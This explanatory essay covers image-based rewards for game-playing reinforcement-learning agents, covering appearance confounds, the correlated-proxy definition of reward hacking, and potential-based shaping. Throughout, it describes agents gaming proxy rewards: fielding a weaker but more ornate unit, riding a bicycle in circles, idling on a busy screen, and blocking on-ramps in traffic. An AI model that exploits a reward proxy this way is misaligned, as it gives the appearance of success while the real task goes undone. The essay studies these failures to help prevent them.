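# Confounds between visual appearance and game value in image-based rewards for game-playing agents

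## Rewards computed from pictures, and how artwork can pass for progress

An image-based reward is computed from the rendered picture of a game, not from its score or internal state. Researchers use such rewards to train game-playing agents, mainly where scoring is rare or the score is hidden or absent. The practice relies on some measurable property of the picture rising as play improves. Often it does, but sometimes because of how the game was drawn. If an artist drew a game's strong units in more detail than its weak ones, a reward for visual detail would steer an agent towards the strong units. The agent would then win battles even though the reward did not measure strategy.

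### Reinforcement learning in a base-building game

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward. In a base-building strategy game, for example, the player gathers resources, puts up buildings, trains units and fights an opponent who is doing the same. The state is everything the game keeps track of at a given moment, including the position and health of every unit, the money in the bank and whatever the opponent has built out of sight. An action is a choice the agent can make, such as ordering a tank or sending infantry across a bridge. After each action, the game moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward, which might be +1 for winning the match, −1 for losing it and 0 the rest of the time.

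The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions, given what it can observe of the state. Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, the sum of rewards from the present step onwards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, the reward for a victory 500 steps away adds less than a hundredth of its undiscounted value to the current return. An agent's true return is the total reward it earns under the game's own rules, and researchers use it to check whether a substitute reward has taught the agent to play.

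A win-or-lose reward is sparse, which *Fill in the Blanks* (2025) defines as being zero for most combinations of state and action and non-zero only upon success or failure. Müller and Kudenko (2026) explain in *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* that this slows learning because every unsuccessful attempt has the same return, so nothing guides the agent until it first succeeds by chance. Even then, it has to work out which of its many actions contributed to the success.

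A more frequent reward does not always solve this problem. *StarCraft II* (2017) introduced the base-building game of that name as a research testbed. Its baseline agents could not learn to beat the easiest built-in opponent, whether they were rewarded for the outcome of the match or at every step based on the game's running score. Much larger training efforts have since produced agents that beat professional players.

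### The picture as a source of reward

A game's renderer is a function g that turns the game's internal state s into a picture g(s). An image-based reward applies a second function, f, to that picture, so the agent receives f(g(s)). (Some versions take a pair of pictures or a short clip.) The artwork is entirely part of g, separate from the rules that fix what a unit costs, how much damage it does and who wins. If a developer replaces every sprite, the small picture that stands for a unit, building or object, the reward may change for every state, while game value, meaning how much a unit or position contributes to winning under the rules, stays the same.

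A renderer can also omit important information about the game while showing irrelevant detail. PC Gamer's *Tactical advantage*, a column on graphics in strategy games, complains that a player of *Combat Mission: Battle for Normandy* can count the rivets on a German Panther tank but cannot easily make out changes in elevation, dense foliage or which units are in trouble. A reward computed from that screen could therefore depend on details like the rivets.

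Researchers accept image-based rewards because the alternatives are awkward. Schmid and Frosio (2026), in *Training a Conditioned Video Game Agent on a VLM Annotated Dataset*, note that collecting rewards in the usual way requires access to the game engine, and that reading the game's memory or reimplementing the game is possible but complex. Someone also has to decide how to weigh the partial rewards. In their chess example, an agent that values pawns too highly may collect pawns and never win the game. Experts often find it easier to describe good play in words than to turn it into numbers. Maksyuta, Bredis and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-Then-Act*, consider retro games and simulators with weak programming interfaces, where a usable reward may not exist but recordings of skilled play do.

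The simplest image-based rewards are calculated from a statistic of the image. *How to Pick Strawberries Safely* (Buckley, O'Hare and Collier, 2022) rewarded an agent for the visual complexity of a base-building game's screen. Novelty rewards are given for reaching screens that the agent has not seen before or could not predict. *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used one in *Venture*, an Atari game with sparse rewards, where the walls and monsters of a newly entered room counted as novel features. In one Pokémon training run, animated flowers triggered a reward of this sort.

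Other rewards come from a model that has learned from labels. An annotator, human or machine, looks at two pictures and marks the better one, and a neural network r then learns scores that reproduce those choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, sets the probability that picture A beats picture B at

exp r(A) / (exp r(A) + exp r(B)).

Text-goal rewards use a model trained on pictures and text to convert the current frame and a written goal into two lists of numbers. The closer the two lists are, the higher the agent's reward.

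The newest family uses a vision-language model to judge the play. Such a model is trained on pictures and text and can score how well an image or clip matches a description or shows progress. Maksyuta and colleagues first train one to put shuffled frames of expert video back in order. The model then ranks the agent's own recent frames, and the reward is the rank correlation, between −1 and 1, of that ranking with the true order. Schmid and Frosio asked a model questions about a racing game, such as whether the car was hitting the barriers, and used its answers on a scale from 0 to 100 as rewards. The families can also be combined. *VLM-AR3L* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model's preference labels to train one reward model that scores single states and another that compares consecutive observations for signs of progress.

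Some papers in this literature hint that a scene's appearance affects its score. Müller and Kudenko describe text-goal rewards as very noisy and often poorly aligned with the intended reward. Maksyuta and colleagues note that an earlier method, VLM-RM, needed changes to the environment for each task, such as new textures or a different camera angle. In a companion paper on labelling game footage, *VLMs for Videogame Data Annotation*, Schmid and Frosio (2026) asked several models whether a car in the demolition game *Wreckfest* was hitting the barrier. One model correctly answered yes, but it cited the on-screen "CRITICAL DAMAGE" warning, which came from earlier damage. The same reasoning would have applied if the car had avoided the barrier while the warning was still showing.

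### The unit confound and the progress confound

An appearance confound is a visual feature that drives the reward and correlates with game value in the tested setting, but does not affect winning. It is hard to spot because the agent still plays well. If the feature were uncorrelated with value, the agent would play poorly and the problem would quickly show up in its true return.

In the unit confound, stronger units happen to have more detailed sprites. For example, a game might have two units, militia with 20 colours in their sprite and knights with 60, and the knights might win most of the fights. If the reward counts the distinct colours on the screen, an agent trained on it learns to field knights, and it wins. If the two sprites are swapped while cost, health and damage stay the same, the same reward teaches the agent to field militia, and it loses. Buckley and colleagues worried about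 this correlation in their own testbed.

Colour can have the same effect as detail. Players in *Too much gold visuals*, a thread on the official *Age of Empires* forum, say that armour is bronze in the Feudal Age, silver or steel in the Castle Age, and gold on units with the final upgrades. These accounts are not official documentation, but they give a realistic case. A reward that rose with the amount of gold on the screen would sensibly favour an upgraded army. Some posters dislike the look, and one objects that even units that cost no gold to train wear it. If the developers made the armour grey in response, the upgraded soldiers would fight as well as before, but the reward for having them would drop.

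The progress confound arises when the renderer draws more, or busier, art when the player is winning. Suppose that each plot of land the player captures fills up with barracks and turrets, and each plot lost goes back to bare sand, much as in the 2022 testbed. Any measure that grows with the amount of art will then track victories, whichever units won them. Swapping the militia and knight sprites would not break this link, but a different convention for showing success would. For example, in a shooting game where the winning player clears the screen of enemies, a reward for busy pictures gives the agent an incentive to leave them alive.

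In this second case, a screen full of buildings is fair evidence that the agent is doing well, because buildings help to win a base-building game. The picture becomes a confound when the agent can improve it without improving its position. For example, an agent that fills the map with walls that take few resources to build increases the amount of art on screen without necessarily raising its chance of winning. If the renderer adds art automatically after each victory, the reward works largely because the image already contains the result. Success in that setting is weak evidence that the measure could recognise a good position by itself.

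### Artwork that signals strength on purpose

Many game designers deliberately link looks to strength. In *Illustrative Rendering in Team Fortress 2*, Valve developers Mitchell, Francke and Eng write that players of their 2007 shooter must identify one another very quickly, at many distances and angles, to assess a possible threat. The artists therefore gave each of the nine character classes its own body proportions, weapons and outline, and tested the designs as plain silhouettes. A set of Valve slides, *Connecting Visuals to Gameplay*, summarizes the silhouettes' purpose as a question for the player, "Run or Attack?"

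Strategy games also use a unit's appearance to signal what it can do. Wayward Strategy's *Unit Design, Clarity of Roles and Redundancy* (2018) observes that players get an idea of an armoured vehicle's abilities from its shape and the size of its cannon, and it criticises *Act of Aggression* for units so alike that the writer had to zoom in to tell them apart. People depend on such cues. *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018) reports that human players did worse when researchers masked visual cues in a game but kept its rules and rewards the same.

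A reward that responds to artwork may reflect real information about the game, put there by someone who knew the rules. An agent that backs away from a large figure with a large gun is behaving sensibly if the game draws dangerous enemies that way. But the information is reliable only while that drawing convention holds, and a new art style or cosmetic update can break the convention without changing the rules.

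It also matters which visual feature carries the signal. The *Team Fortress 2* artists left out fine detail where they could and put the signal into the characters' outlines. A reward that counted colours or texture would largely miss that signal and respond to whatever incidental detail remained.

### A survey of card art

*Deceptive Game Design?* (Kallabis, Bertram and Rupp, 2025) tested whether artwork, which might mislead an image-based reward, also misleads people who know a game's rules. The study used *Magic: The Gathering*, a collectible card game in which players routinely judge how strong a card is. Five language models wrote the text of new cards, and an image generator illustrated each card twice, once in a cute and harmless style and once in a heroic and mighty one. Each card also had a version without a picture. All versions of a card had the same abilities and numbers.

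The survey used 15 cards and had 62 participants, after the researchers dropped three who had finished in under six minutes. Participants believed the survey was about how well AI can design cards. They rated each card from 1 (too weak) through 4 (balanced) to 7 (too strong). Three groups saw different pairings of card and style. Of the participants, 43.5 per cent called themselves competitive tournament players and another 41.9 per cent played regularly. A check at the end confirmed that nearly all of them could tell the two styles apart.

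Style made almost no difference on average. Heroic cards scored 4.10, cards without a picture 4.07 and cute cards 3.92. The gap between heroic and cute cards was 0.12 standard deviations, below the usual threshold of 0.2 for a small effect, and was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). However, heroic cards received the top rating 21 times, compared with 11 times for cute cards.

Kallabis and colleagues found at least a small effect for about half of the individual cards. But each card had only about twenty ratings in each style, so chance alone would put roughly half the cards above the 0.2 threshold for a small effect. Only one card showed significant differences, with the version without a picture scoring higher (5.1) than both the cute version (4.32) and the heroic one (4.37). With three comparisons on each of 15 cards, one or two such results are expected by chance.

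After adjusting for each card's overall strength, the researchers subtracted each participant's average rating for cute cards from their average for heroic ones. The differences formed a bell curve centred near zero, with some participants rating the heroic cards higher and others the cute ones. The researchers conclude that style slightly misleads some players, in opposite directions that cancel in the average. They may well be right, but each person rated only about five cards in each style, and these experts often disagreed by two or three points about the same card even when it had no picture. Scatter of that size would produce differences on both sides of zero even if the art had no effect.

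The participants also had the rules text printed on every card, and most of them had spent years learning to judge a card by it. An image-based reward usually lacks this advantage.

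## When an appearance-dependent reward misleads an agent: the theory

An image-based reward misleads an agent when it ranks the agent's options differently from the rules of the game. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, write ψ for the renderer, which turns a game state s into an image. The agent receives the reward r(ψ(s)), while the game's rules set the true reward R(s). The choice of ψ can determine whether training works. In one test, Rocamonde and colleagues could train an agent to drive a car up a hill only after adding textures to the scene.

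### A game with two units

Take a base-building game cut down to a single decision. Before each battle the agent chooses between a strong unit, which wins 80 per cent of its battles, and a weak unit, which wins 50 per cent. A win counts +1 and a loss −1, so the average true reward per battle is

strong: 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6

weak: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0

The agent instead receives a reward equal to the complexity of what the renderer draws. After a win, the renderer draws the unit's art on the captured ground, and after a loss it draws nothing, so the reward is zero. Suppose the strong unit is a plain tank whose art scores 2, and the weak unit is an ornate walker whose art scores 5. The average image reward is then 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the strong unit and 0.5 × 5 = 2.5 for the weak one. An agent that maximises this reward always fields the weak unit, and its true return is zero.

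More generally, if a unit wins with probability p, its art scores a, and the picture of a defeat scores d, its average image reward is

p·a + (1 − p)·d = d + p(a − d)

The outcome depends on all three numbers:

| Art | Strong unit's art | Weak unit's art | Picture of defeat | Reward for strong | Reward for weak | Agent picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak unit ornate | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 | 2.5 | weak |
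| Equal art | 3 | 3 | 0 | 2.4 | 1.5 | strong |
| Strong unit ornate | 5 | 2 | 0 | 4.0 | 1.0 | strong |
| Equal art, defeats drawn as wreckage | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 3.5 | weak |

When the art is equal, the agent picks the strong unit because it wins more often and every win adds a picture. When the strong unit is the ornate one, the agent makes the same choice, but its reason depends on the art. If a rule change cut that unit's win rate to 25 per cent, the agent would still pick it, since 0.25 × 5 is more than 1.0. In the wreckage case, a lost battle looks busier than a won one, so the unit that loses more often earns more reward.

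A difference in strength between two units gives some protection against misleading art. With blank defeats, if the units win 80 and 50 per cent of their battles, the agent chooses correctly as long as the weak unit's art is less than 1.6 times as complex as the strong unit's. This limit is the ratio of the win rates, so it falls to 1.1 for units that win 55 and 50 per cent. Art therefore misleads the agent most easily when the units are close in strength, which is also when a player most needs guidance.

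### Reward hacking as a broken correlation

A researcher who checked the image reward before training might have found nothing wrong with it. Suppose the weak unit has the ornate art, and the researcher records a player who fields the two units equally often. Four things can happen in a battle:

- the strong unit wins (40 per cent of battles; true reward 1, image reward 2)
- the strong unit loses (10 per cent; −1 and 0)
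- the weak unit wins (25 per cent; 1 and 5)
- the weak unit loses (25 per cent; −1 and 0)

Across these battles, the two rewards have a high correlation of 0.79. But an agent trained on the image reward switches entirely to the weak unit, and its average true reward drops from the player's 0.3 to 0.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define reward hacking in a way that covers this case. They start from a base policy π₀, such as ordinary human play. A substitute reward R̃ is a correlated proxy for the true reward R if the two have a positive correlation over the states and actions that the base policy visits:

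ρ = E₀[ (R̃ − J(π₀, R̃)) / σ̃ × (R − J(π₀, R)) / σ ] > 0

Here E₀ is the average over those visits, J(π, R) is the average discounted reward of policy π under R, and σ̃ and σ are the standard deviations of the two rewards. Reward hacking occurs when a policy π optimised for R̃ does worse than the base policy by the true measure:

J(π, R) < J(π₀, R)

The proxy is hackable if a policy that is optimal for R̃ does this. In the two-unit game, the base policy is the recorded player, with J = 0.3, and the optimal policy for the image reward has J = 0.

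Requiring a positive correlation excludes rewards that nobody would take for a proxy. For example, an agent trained on −R would play terribly, but −R never correlated with success. An agent must also do worse than the base policy to count as having hacked its reward, so falling short of the best possible play is not enough. Laidlaw and colleagues object that an earlier, much stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues (2022) counts a proxy as safe only if it equals the true reward up to scaling. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the newer definition in its proofs.

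The choice of base policy affects whether the agent's behavior counts as reward hacking. If the recorded player had used only the strong unit, the image reward would have been 2 after every win and 0 after every loss, a correlation of 1. The agent would still have switched to the weak unit after trying it, because the recordings contained no images of that unit's victories. If the player had used only the weak unit, the correlation would again have been 1, and the trained agent would have played exactly as the player did. By the definition, that is not reward hacking, although the reward is no better than before.

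Measuring the correlation again after training may not help either. The trained agent fields only the weak unit, so its image reward is 5 after a win and 0 after a loss, and the correlation over its own battles is 1. The reward follows winning perfectly among battles fought with the same unit, but it favors the weak unit over the stronger one. The correlation can't detect this when the agent fields only one unit, but the true return can.

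In the environments that Laidlaw and colleagues tested, the correlation itself broke down because optimisation took the agent to situations that the base policy rarely reached. One environment was a traffic simulator in which a few self-driving cars share the road with human drivers. Average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes while everyone drives normally. But when the self-driving cars were trained to maximise it, they blocked the on-ramps so that traffic already on the highway could move freely, and the cars behind them waited indefinitely.

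Another of their environments has a reward closer to an image-based one. In a small grid world, a robot earns true reward for keeping tomato plants watered. The proxy adds a bonus for standing in a sprinkler, where all the plants appear watered. The base policy scored a median of 5.86 in true reward, a policy trained on the proxy scored 2.35, and one trained directly on the true reward scored 8.54.

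Their remedy is to penalise the agent for straying from the situations that the base policy visits. The agent maximises

J(π, R̃) − λ√χ²,  with λ = σ̃√(1 − ρ²)

where χ² measures how far the states and actions visited by π differ from those visited by π₀. In the tomato world the best version of this penalty raised the true score to 9.17, higher than training on the true reward had managed.

In the two-unit game, the same penalty prevents the damage to the agent's play but does not improve it. If x is the share of battles in which the agent fields the weak unit, its image reward is 1.6 + 0.9x and √χ² is |2x − 1|. With λ about 1.18, the penalised reward is highest at x = 0.5, so the agent copies the recorded player and keeps the average of 0.3. It never moves towards the strong unit because the image reward is higher for the weak one. Setting λ by this formula also requires ρ, and therefore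 at least some true rewards from the base policy, which may not be available in a game with a hidden score. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) takes a more cautious approach and trains the agent against a set of rewards that correlate well enough with the true one.

### Which swap exposes which confound

An experimenter can change the three variables in d + p(a − d) separately. The win rate p depends on the task, a on the unit's art, and d on how the game shows defeat.

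Swapping the two units' art exposes the unit confound. If the strong unit starts with the ornate art, the swap changes the rewards from 4.0 for the strong unit and 1.0 for the weak one to 1.6 and 2.5. The agent changes its choice even though neither unit fights any differently. Art can also affect the rewards without changing the agent's choice. If the strong unit's art scored 3 and the weak unit's 2.5, a swap would change the rewards from 2.4 and 1.25 to 2.0 and 1.5. The agent would keep fielding the strong unit, but that unit's advantage would shrink from 1.15 to 0.5. An experimenter should therefore check how the gap between the rewards changes, as well as which unit the agent chooses.

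Swapping the task removes the unit confound instead of measuring it. Suppose the experimenter replaces the battles with a pole-balancing task in which one push keeps the pole up 80 per cent of the time and another 50 per cent. After each success the renderer draws one of the two old sprites at random, whose scores average 3.5, and after each failure it draws nothing. The average rewards for the two pushes are therefore 2.8 and 1.75, so the agent learns to balance the pole. The link between strong units and detailed sprites cannot explain this result, because the pushes have no sprites of their own.

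However, the task swap gives 2.8 against 1.75 whichever unit had the ornate art in the original game, because the average of 2 and 5 is the same either way. The image reward favors the right unit in only one of those two games. A successful task swap therefore shows that the reward can work without the unit confound, but not whether the confound helped or hurt in the original battles. Buckley and colleagues ran a swap of this kind with CartPole, and their agents still learned. However, their renderer still drew more after a success, so the progress confound survived the swap and could account for the whole effect.

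Changing how the renderer draws defeat tests that explanation. Suppose the art for both units scores 3, and wreckage that scores 4 replaces the blank ground. The reward for the better option then rises from 2.4 to 3.2, but the reward for the worse option rises from 1.5 to 3.5, so the agent starts to prefer the option that loses more often. In the pole-balancing version, the same change makes the rewards 3.6 and 3.75, and the agent learns the push that drops the pole more often. When both units have equal art, the image reward favours the better option only if the picture of victory scores higher than the picture of defeat. If the two pictures score the same, the agent has no preference. A measure of visual detail would fail this test, while a scorer that could tell wreckage from a working base would pass.

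### Rewarding the level of the picture

So far the agent has received only the image reward, but researchers often add such a reward to the game's own. Buckley and colleagues gave their agent the complexity score after every battle and a separate reward for surviving to the end of the episode. Adding a reward to speed up learning is called reward shaping. The true reward does not automatically outweigh a misleading image reward. In the first version of the two-unit game, the true and image rewards sum to 0.6 + 1.6 = 2.2 for the strong unit and 0 + 2.5 = 2.5 for the weak one, so the agent still chooses the weak unit.

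In a longer game, an agent can also collect the same reward repeatedly. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrate this with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at its destination. A designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forwards now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so the bicycle gains a point each time it goes forwards and back, and riding in circles becomes better than arriving. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) reported the same behaviour in an experiment where a simulated bicycle circled its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

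A reward for the level of visual complexity can have the same effect even if the agent never circles. Suppose an agent has built a base whose picture scores 5, and one more attack would win the game, earn +1 and end the episode. With a discount factor of 0.99, sitting still and collecting 5 at every step is worth 5 / (1 − 0.99) = 500, so the agent has no reason to attack.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows that even a small reward for an intermediate state can mislead an agent. In its example, a common state is worth 0, a stepping stone −1 and a goal a large amount M. After reaching the goal, the agent returns to the common state, which it can leave only with a small probability ε at each step. With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, the best policy is to keep going round this loop, which earns an average of 0.97 per step. If the designer instead sets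 the stepping stone's reward to M/20, or 5, staying there yields 5 per step, while going round the loop yields about 1.03. The agent therefore stays, and its true reward is −1 per step, the worst possible. The paper also describes a similar case in the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge*, where an agent trained on a learned reward remained at the top of a ladder it was supposed to use to reach a key.

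This is a particular danger for rewards learned from screenshot comparisons. A person who marks one position as better than another usually means that it has better prospects, so the labels reflect a position's value more than any reward earned in it. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose between single moves in this way, the standard learning method recovers the value function and uses it as a reward. Even a perfectly accurate judge of positions could therefore produce a misleading reward.

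### Rewarding changes in the picture

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids these problems. The designer chooses a function Φ, called the potential, which gives each state a number. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the true reward plus

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The agent gains reward when the potential rises and loses reward when it falls. In the bicycle example, if each place on the route has a potential 3 points higher than the one before, a step forwards gains 2 points and a step back loses 4. Going forwards and then back loses 2 points overall, the same as without shaping.

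The guarantee follows from adding up the extra rewards. Over an episode of three steps, the discounted total is

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and only the two ends remain. For an episode of N steps,

shaped return = true return + γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The agent's actions cannot affect Φ(s₀), because the episode starts there, but they can affect the state in which it ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings, one worth 0 with a potential of 1,000 and the other worth 100 with a potential of 10. For any γ above 10/99, the agent prefers the ending worth 0. The solution is to set Φ to zero wherever an episode stops, including at a time limit. The shaped return is then the true return minus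 Φ(s₀). As *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) notes, this shifts every policy's score by the same amount, so their ranking does not change.

The two-unit game, with visual complexity as Φ, shows why the end condition matters. In a ten-battle episode that starts from blank ground, with γ = 1, the complexity scores of the first nine pictures cancel. If the tenth picture keeps its score, that score stays in the total, and the best policy is to field the strong unit nine times and then the weak unit in the final battle, where the weak unit again earns 2.5 against 2.2 for the strong one. If the last potential is set to zero, the shaping adds nothing to the total, and ten battles with the strong unit are worth 6, against 0 with the weak one. In a game that ends on an elaborate victory screen, the designer therefore has to set that screen's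 potential to zero, regardless of its complexity.

The agent with the finished base now has a reason to attack as well. Each step of waiting gives a reward of 0.99 × 5 − 5 = −0.05, and waiting forever gives a discounted total of −5. Attacking gives 1 + 0 − 5 = −4. Attacking is therefore better by 1 point, the same margin as under the game's own rules.

Ng and colleagues also proved the converse that any other kind of added reward, except a rescaling of the true reward, may produce a worse policy unless the designer knows more about the task. The proof does not require Φ to be accurate. Buckley and colleagues describe the guarantee as holding when the potential is highest at the goal state, but the theorem has no such condition, and the end condition sets the potential of a final state to zero.

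### What a misleading potential can still do

A poor potential can slow learning. At first the agent does not know that the bonus for an ornate picture will be subtracted from later rewards. If it starts by valuing all later states at zero, its early estimates in the two-unit game are 2.5 for the weak unit and 2.2 for the strong one, the same mistake as before. The preference disappears only after the agent learns that ornate pictures lead to lower rewards later. Wiewiora showed that potential-based shaping is equivalent to giving the agent different initial estimates, according to *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (2024). A misleading Φ is therefore equivalent to poor initial estimates, which further experience can correct.

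With such a guess, the attack that wins the game yields an immediate reward of −4, and the agent has to learn that waiting is even worse. Müller and Kudenko avoid this problem by keeping the potential between 0 and 0.9 in tasks where reaching the goal is worth 1, so the winning step always has a positive reward.

The experiments support the theory fairly well, though they used simulated robot arms rather than games. Scores learned from a vision-language model's preferences improved on the task's own sparse reward in all five tasks of the main comparison when used as a potential. When the scores were added directly as a reward, a method called RL-VLM-F, they helped in two of these tasks but interfered with learning in the other three. In two further tasks, where the model's labels were no better than chance, agents with potential-based shaping still did slightly better than those without shaping,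 while the direct reward made performance worse.

Müller and Kudenko also replaced the model with artificial labels of known accuracy in a door-opening task. When every label was wrong, the agents learned more slowly at first than agents with no shaping, but they still learned the task. They eventually overtook the unshaped agents, perhaps because the misleading reward made them explore more. The theorem does not guarantee this recovery, because it concerns which policy is best, and an agent may run out of training time before finding that policy.

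The potential may also change during training. For example, the 2022 measure of visual complexity depends on the lowest value seen so far, so the same picture can score differently at different times. Müller and Kudenko cite a 2012 proof that the guarantee still holds when the potential changes, and they recalculate the shaping rewards of stored experience whenever they update their potential. According to Bahrpeyma's 2026 review of adaptive shaping methods, *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, the guarantee needs extra conditions when training uses stored experience or rescales rewards.

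The greater limitation is that potential-based shaping needs a true reward. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) observes that in a game that rewards only reaching a goal, every episode that misses the goal has the same return once the final potential is zero. If the game supplies no reward, every policy has the same return, and the agent has nothing to learn from. Researchers who cannot read the score have to use the picture as the reward, and the theorem does not cover that case.

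## Visual complexity as a reward: how it is computed and what it responds to

The two-unit game took each sprite's complexity score as given, but Buckley and colleagues had to compute such a score from pixels. They wanted a reward that did not depend on a designer's opinion of good play, so they drew on ecology and evolutionary biology. They argued that living systems gather resources, invest them and defend what they have built, much as a player does in a base-building game, and that successful systems tend to produce more entropy and become more complex. A picture of a thriving base should therefore show more entropy, or more complexity, than one of a failing base. The paper defines a separate reward for each, called visual entropy and visual complexity.

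### Visual entropy: a count of pixel values

Visual entropy is the number of distinct pixel values in the picture. Despite its name, it is not the Shannon entropy of information theory, which also depends on how common each value is. If a fraction p of the pixels has a particular value, the Shannon entropy in bits is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over all the values present. On a tile of 16 pixels, four by four, both numbers are easy to compute by hand. Each colour of a checkerboard covers half the tile, which gives 2 × ½ × 1 = 1 bit. If all 16 pixels differ, each value has p = 1/16, which gives 16 × 1/16 × 4 = 4 bits.

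| Tile | Distinct values | Shannon entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Flat grey | 1 | 0 bits |
| Black and white checkerboard | 2 | 1 bit |
| Left half black, right half white | 2 | 1 bit |
| 16 shades in order, dark to light | 16 | 4 bits |
| The same 16 shades scrambled into noise | 16 | 4 bits |

Neither score depends on how the pixels are arranged. Shuffling the pixels in a screenshot of a fortified base would turn the image into noise without changing either score.

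The count and the entropy differ when some values are rare. A single white pixel on a black tile gives a count of 2, the same as the checkerboard, but an entropy of only 0.34 bits. A stray pixel in a new colour therefore adds as much to the count as a whole building in that colour. A second identical barracks leaves the count unchanged, because the first already added its colours. In a game whose sprites share a small palette, the count would stop rising once every colour had appeared, however large the base became.

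Buckley and colleagues consider the count good enough for simple graphics and suggest a measure of the diversity of pixel values for more advanced ones. Shannon entropy is the obvious candidate. *JoLT* (2026) scored the output of four image-generation methods and found that the entropy of their brightness values was always within half a bit of the 8-bit maximum, too similar to distinguish the methods. The methods differed more on other measures, with the leading one beating its strongest rival by 29 per cent on the density of edges and by 47 per cent on how sharply brightness changed.

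### Kolmogorov complexity and effective complexity

The visual complexity reward is based on description length. The Kolmogorov complexity of a picture is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A few lines of code can print a black and white checkerboard of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels. If coin tosses decided the colour of each pixel, a program could do little better than list all one million colours. No program can find the shortest description of every picture, so researchers often use the size of a compressed file instead. *Finding the Edge of Chaos in a Ferromagnet* (2026) uses the size of PNG files to measure the complexity of two-colour grids. A fully ordered grid compresses to a very small file.

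This measure depends on arrangement, unlike the pixel count, but it gives noise the highest score. Buckley and colleagues reject it because it would rank a picture of a living system below a screen of static.

The physicists Gell-Mann and Lloyd define effective complexity as the length of a tightly compressed description of an object's regularities, leaving out whatever is random. Ay, Müller and Szkoła (2008) make this definition precise in *Effective Complexity and its Relation to Logical Depth*. They consider random processes that could plausibly have produced a picture. Describing such a process E takes K(E) bits, and its entropy H(E) measures how random it is. A process qualifies if the picture is a typical result of it and if K(E) + H(E) is close to the picture's own Kolmogorov complexity. The picture's effective complexity is the lowest K(E) among the processes that qualify.

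The description "toss a coin for each of a million pixels" qualifies for the coin-toss picture. Only the pixel count in that description grows with the picture, and it takes about log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 20 bits. The picture's Kolmogorov complexity is about a million bits, while its effective complexity is close to 20 bits, apart from smaller terms. Ay and colleagues proved that the same holds for every incompressible string of digits.

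Deciding what counts as a regularity is difficult. McAllister (2003), in *Effective Complexity as a Measure of Information Content*, argues that a set of data has no single effective complexity, because the value depends on what the investigator is interested in. According to *Measuring complexity* (2019), Gell-Mann and Lloyd acknowledged this subjectivity. *Effective complexity of stationary process realizations* (2010) quotes their warning that without further conditions on the definition, "every entity would come out simple". A reply to McAllister, *Effective Complexity* (2020), accepts that the value is not unique but argues that a well-defined context could determine it.

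In a strategy game, the rules could supply that context. A player would treat the line of turrets across a bridge as a regularity and the grain of the sand as noise, while an artist might do the reverse. Buckley and colleagues cite McAllister's criticism and agree that the choice of implementation is open. They make that choice using a neural network that has no access to the rules.

### The network and the formula

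The network is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses a picture into a short list of numbers, and its decoder produces an approximate copy of the picture from that list. Training reduces the difference between the original and the copy. The list had 256 numbers, or latent dimensions, a size the researchers chose after trying several settings. A colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels holds 786,432 numbers, so the network must learn patterns that let it discard nearly all of them. Training ran for 2,000 epochs, or rounds, each with 320 training images and 32 images for checking the result.

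The encoder is a residual network, in which shortcuts carry information past groups of layers so that very deep networks can be trained. Buckley and colleagues wanted many layers because they expected complex systems to be hierarchical, with small parts inside larger ones. Each layer contains filters that slide across its input. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing how strongly one pattern, such as a vertical edge, appears at each spot.

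To score a picture, the researchers divide it into n sub-images of 512 by 512 pixels and pass them through the encoder. They then add up the entropy H of every feature map, over the n sub-images, the m layers and the l filters in each layer:

C = Σᵢ Σⱼ Σₖ H(i, j, k)

The reward places this sum on a scale between the lowest value met so far and the highest value possible:

visual complexity = (C − C_min) / (C_max − C_min)

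The paper does not explain how H is computed for a feature map, whose values are not limited to a fixed set of shades, or how C_max is obtained. The usual method would be to sort the values into bins and apply Shannon's formula. With 256 bins, a map could score at most 8 bits, and an 8-by-8 map at most 6.

The sum is also a doubtful estimate of a description's length. The compressed description is the list of 256 numbers at the bottleneck, but the formula adds up the entropy of the intermediate maps instead, and many of these overlap. If two filters respond to the same edge, that edge counts twice, and a network with twice as many similar filters would give the same picture roughly twice the raw score.

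### Does the formula exclude noise?

The formula printed by Buckley and colleagues has no term for reconstruction accuracy. The encoder produces its feature maps before the decoder attempts a copy, so the maps contribute the same entropy whether the copy is good or bad. Buckley and colleagues argue that their measure does not reward noise, because noise cannot pass through the bottleneck, the decoder would rebuild it badly, and taking the accuracy of the copy into account would exclude it. That argument requires a score that falls as the copy gets worse.

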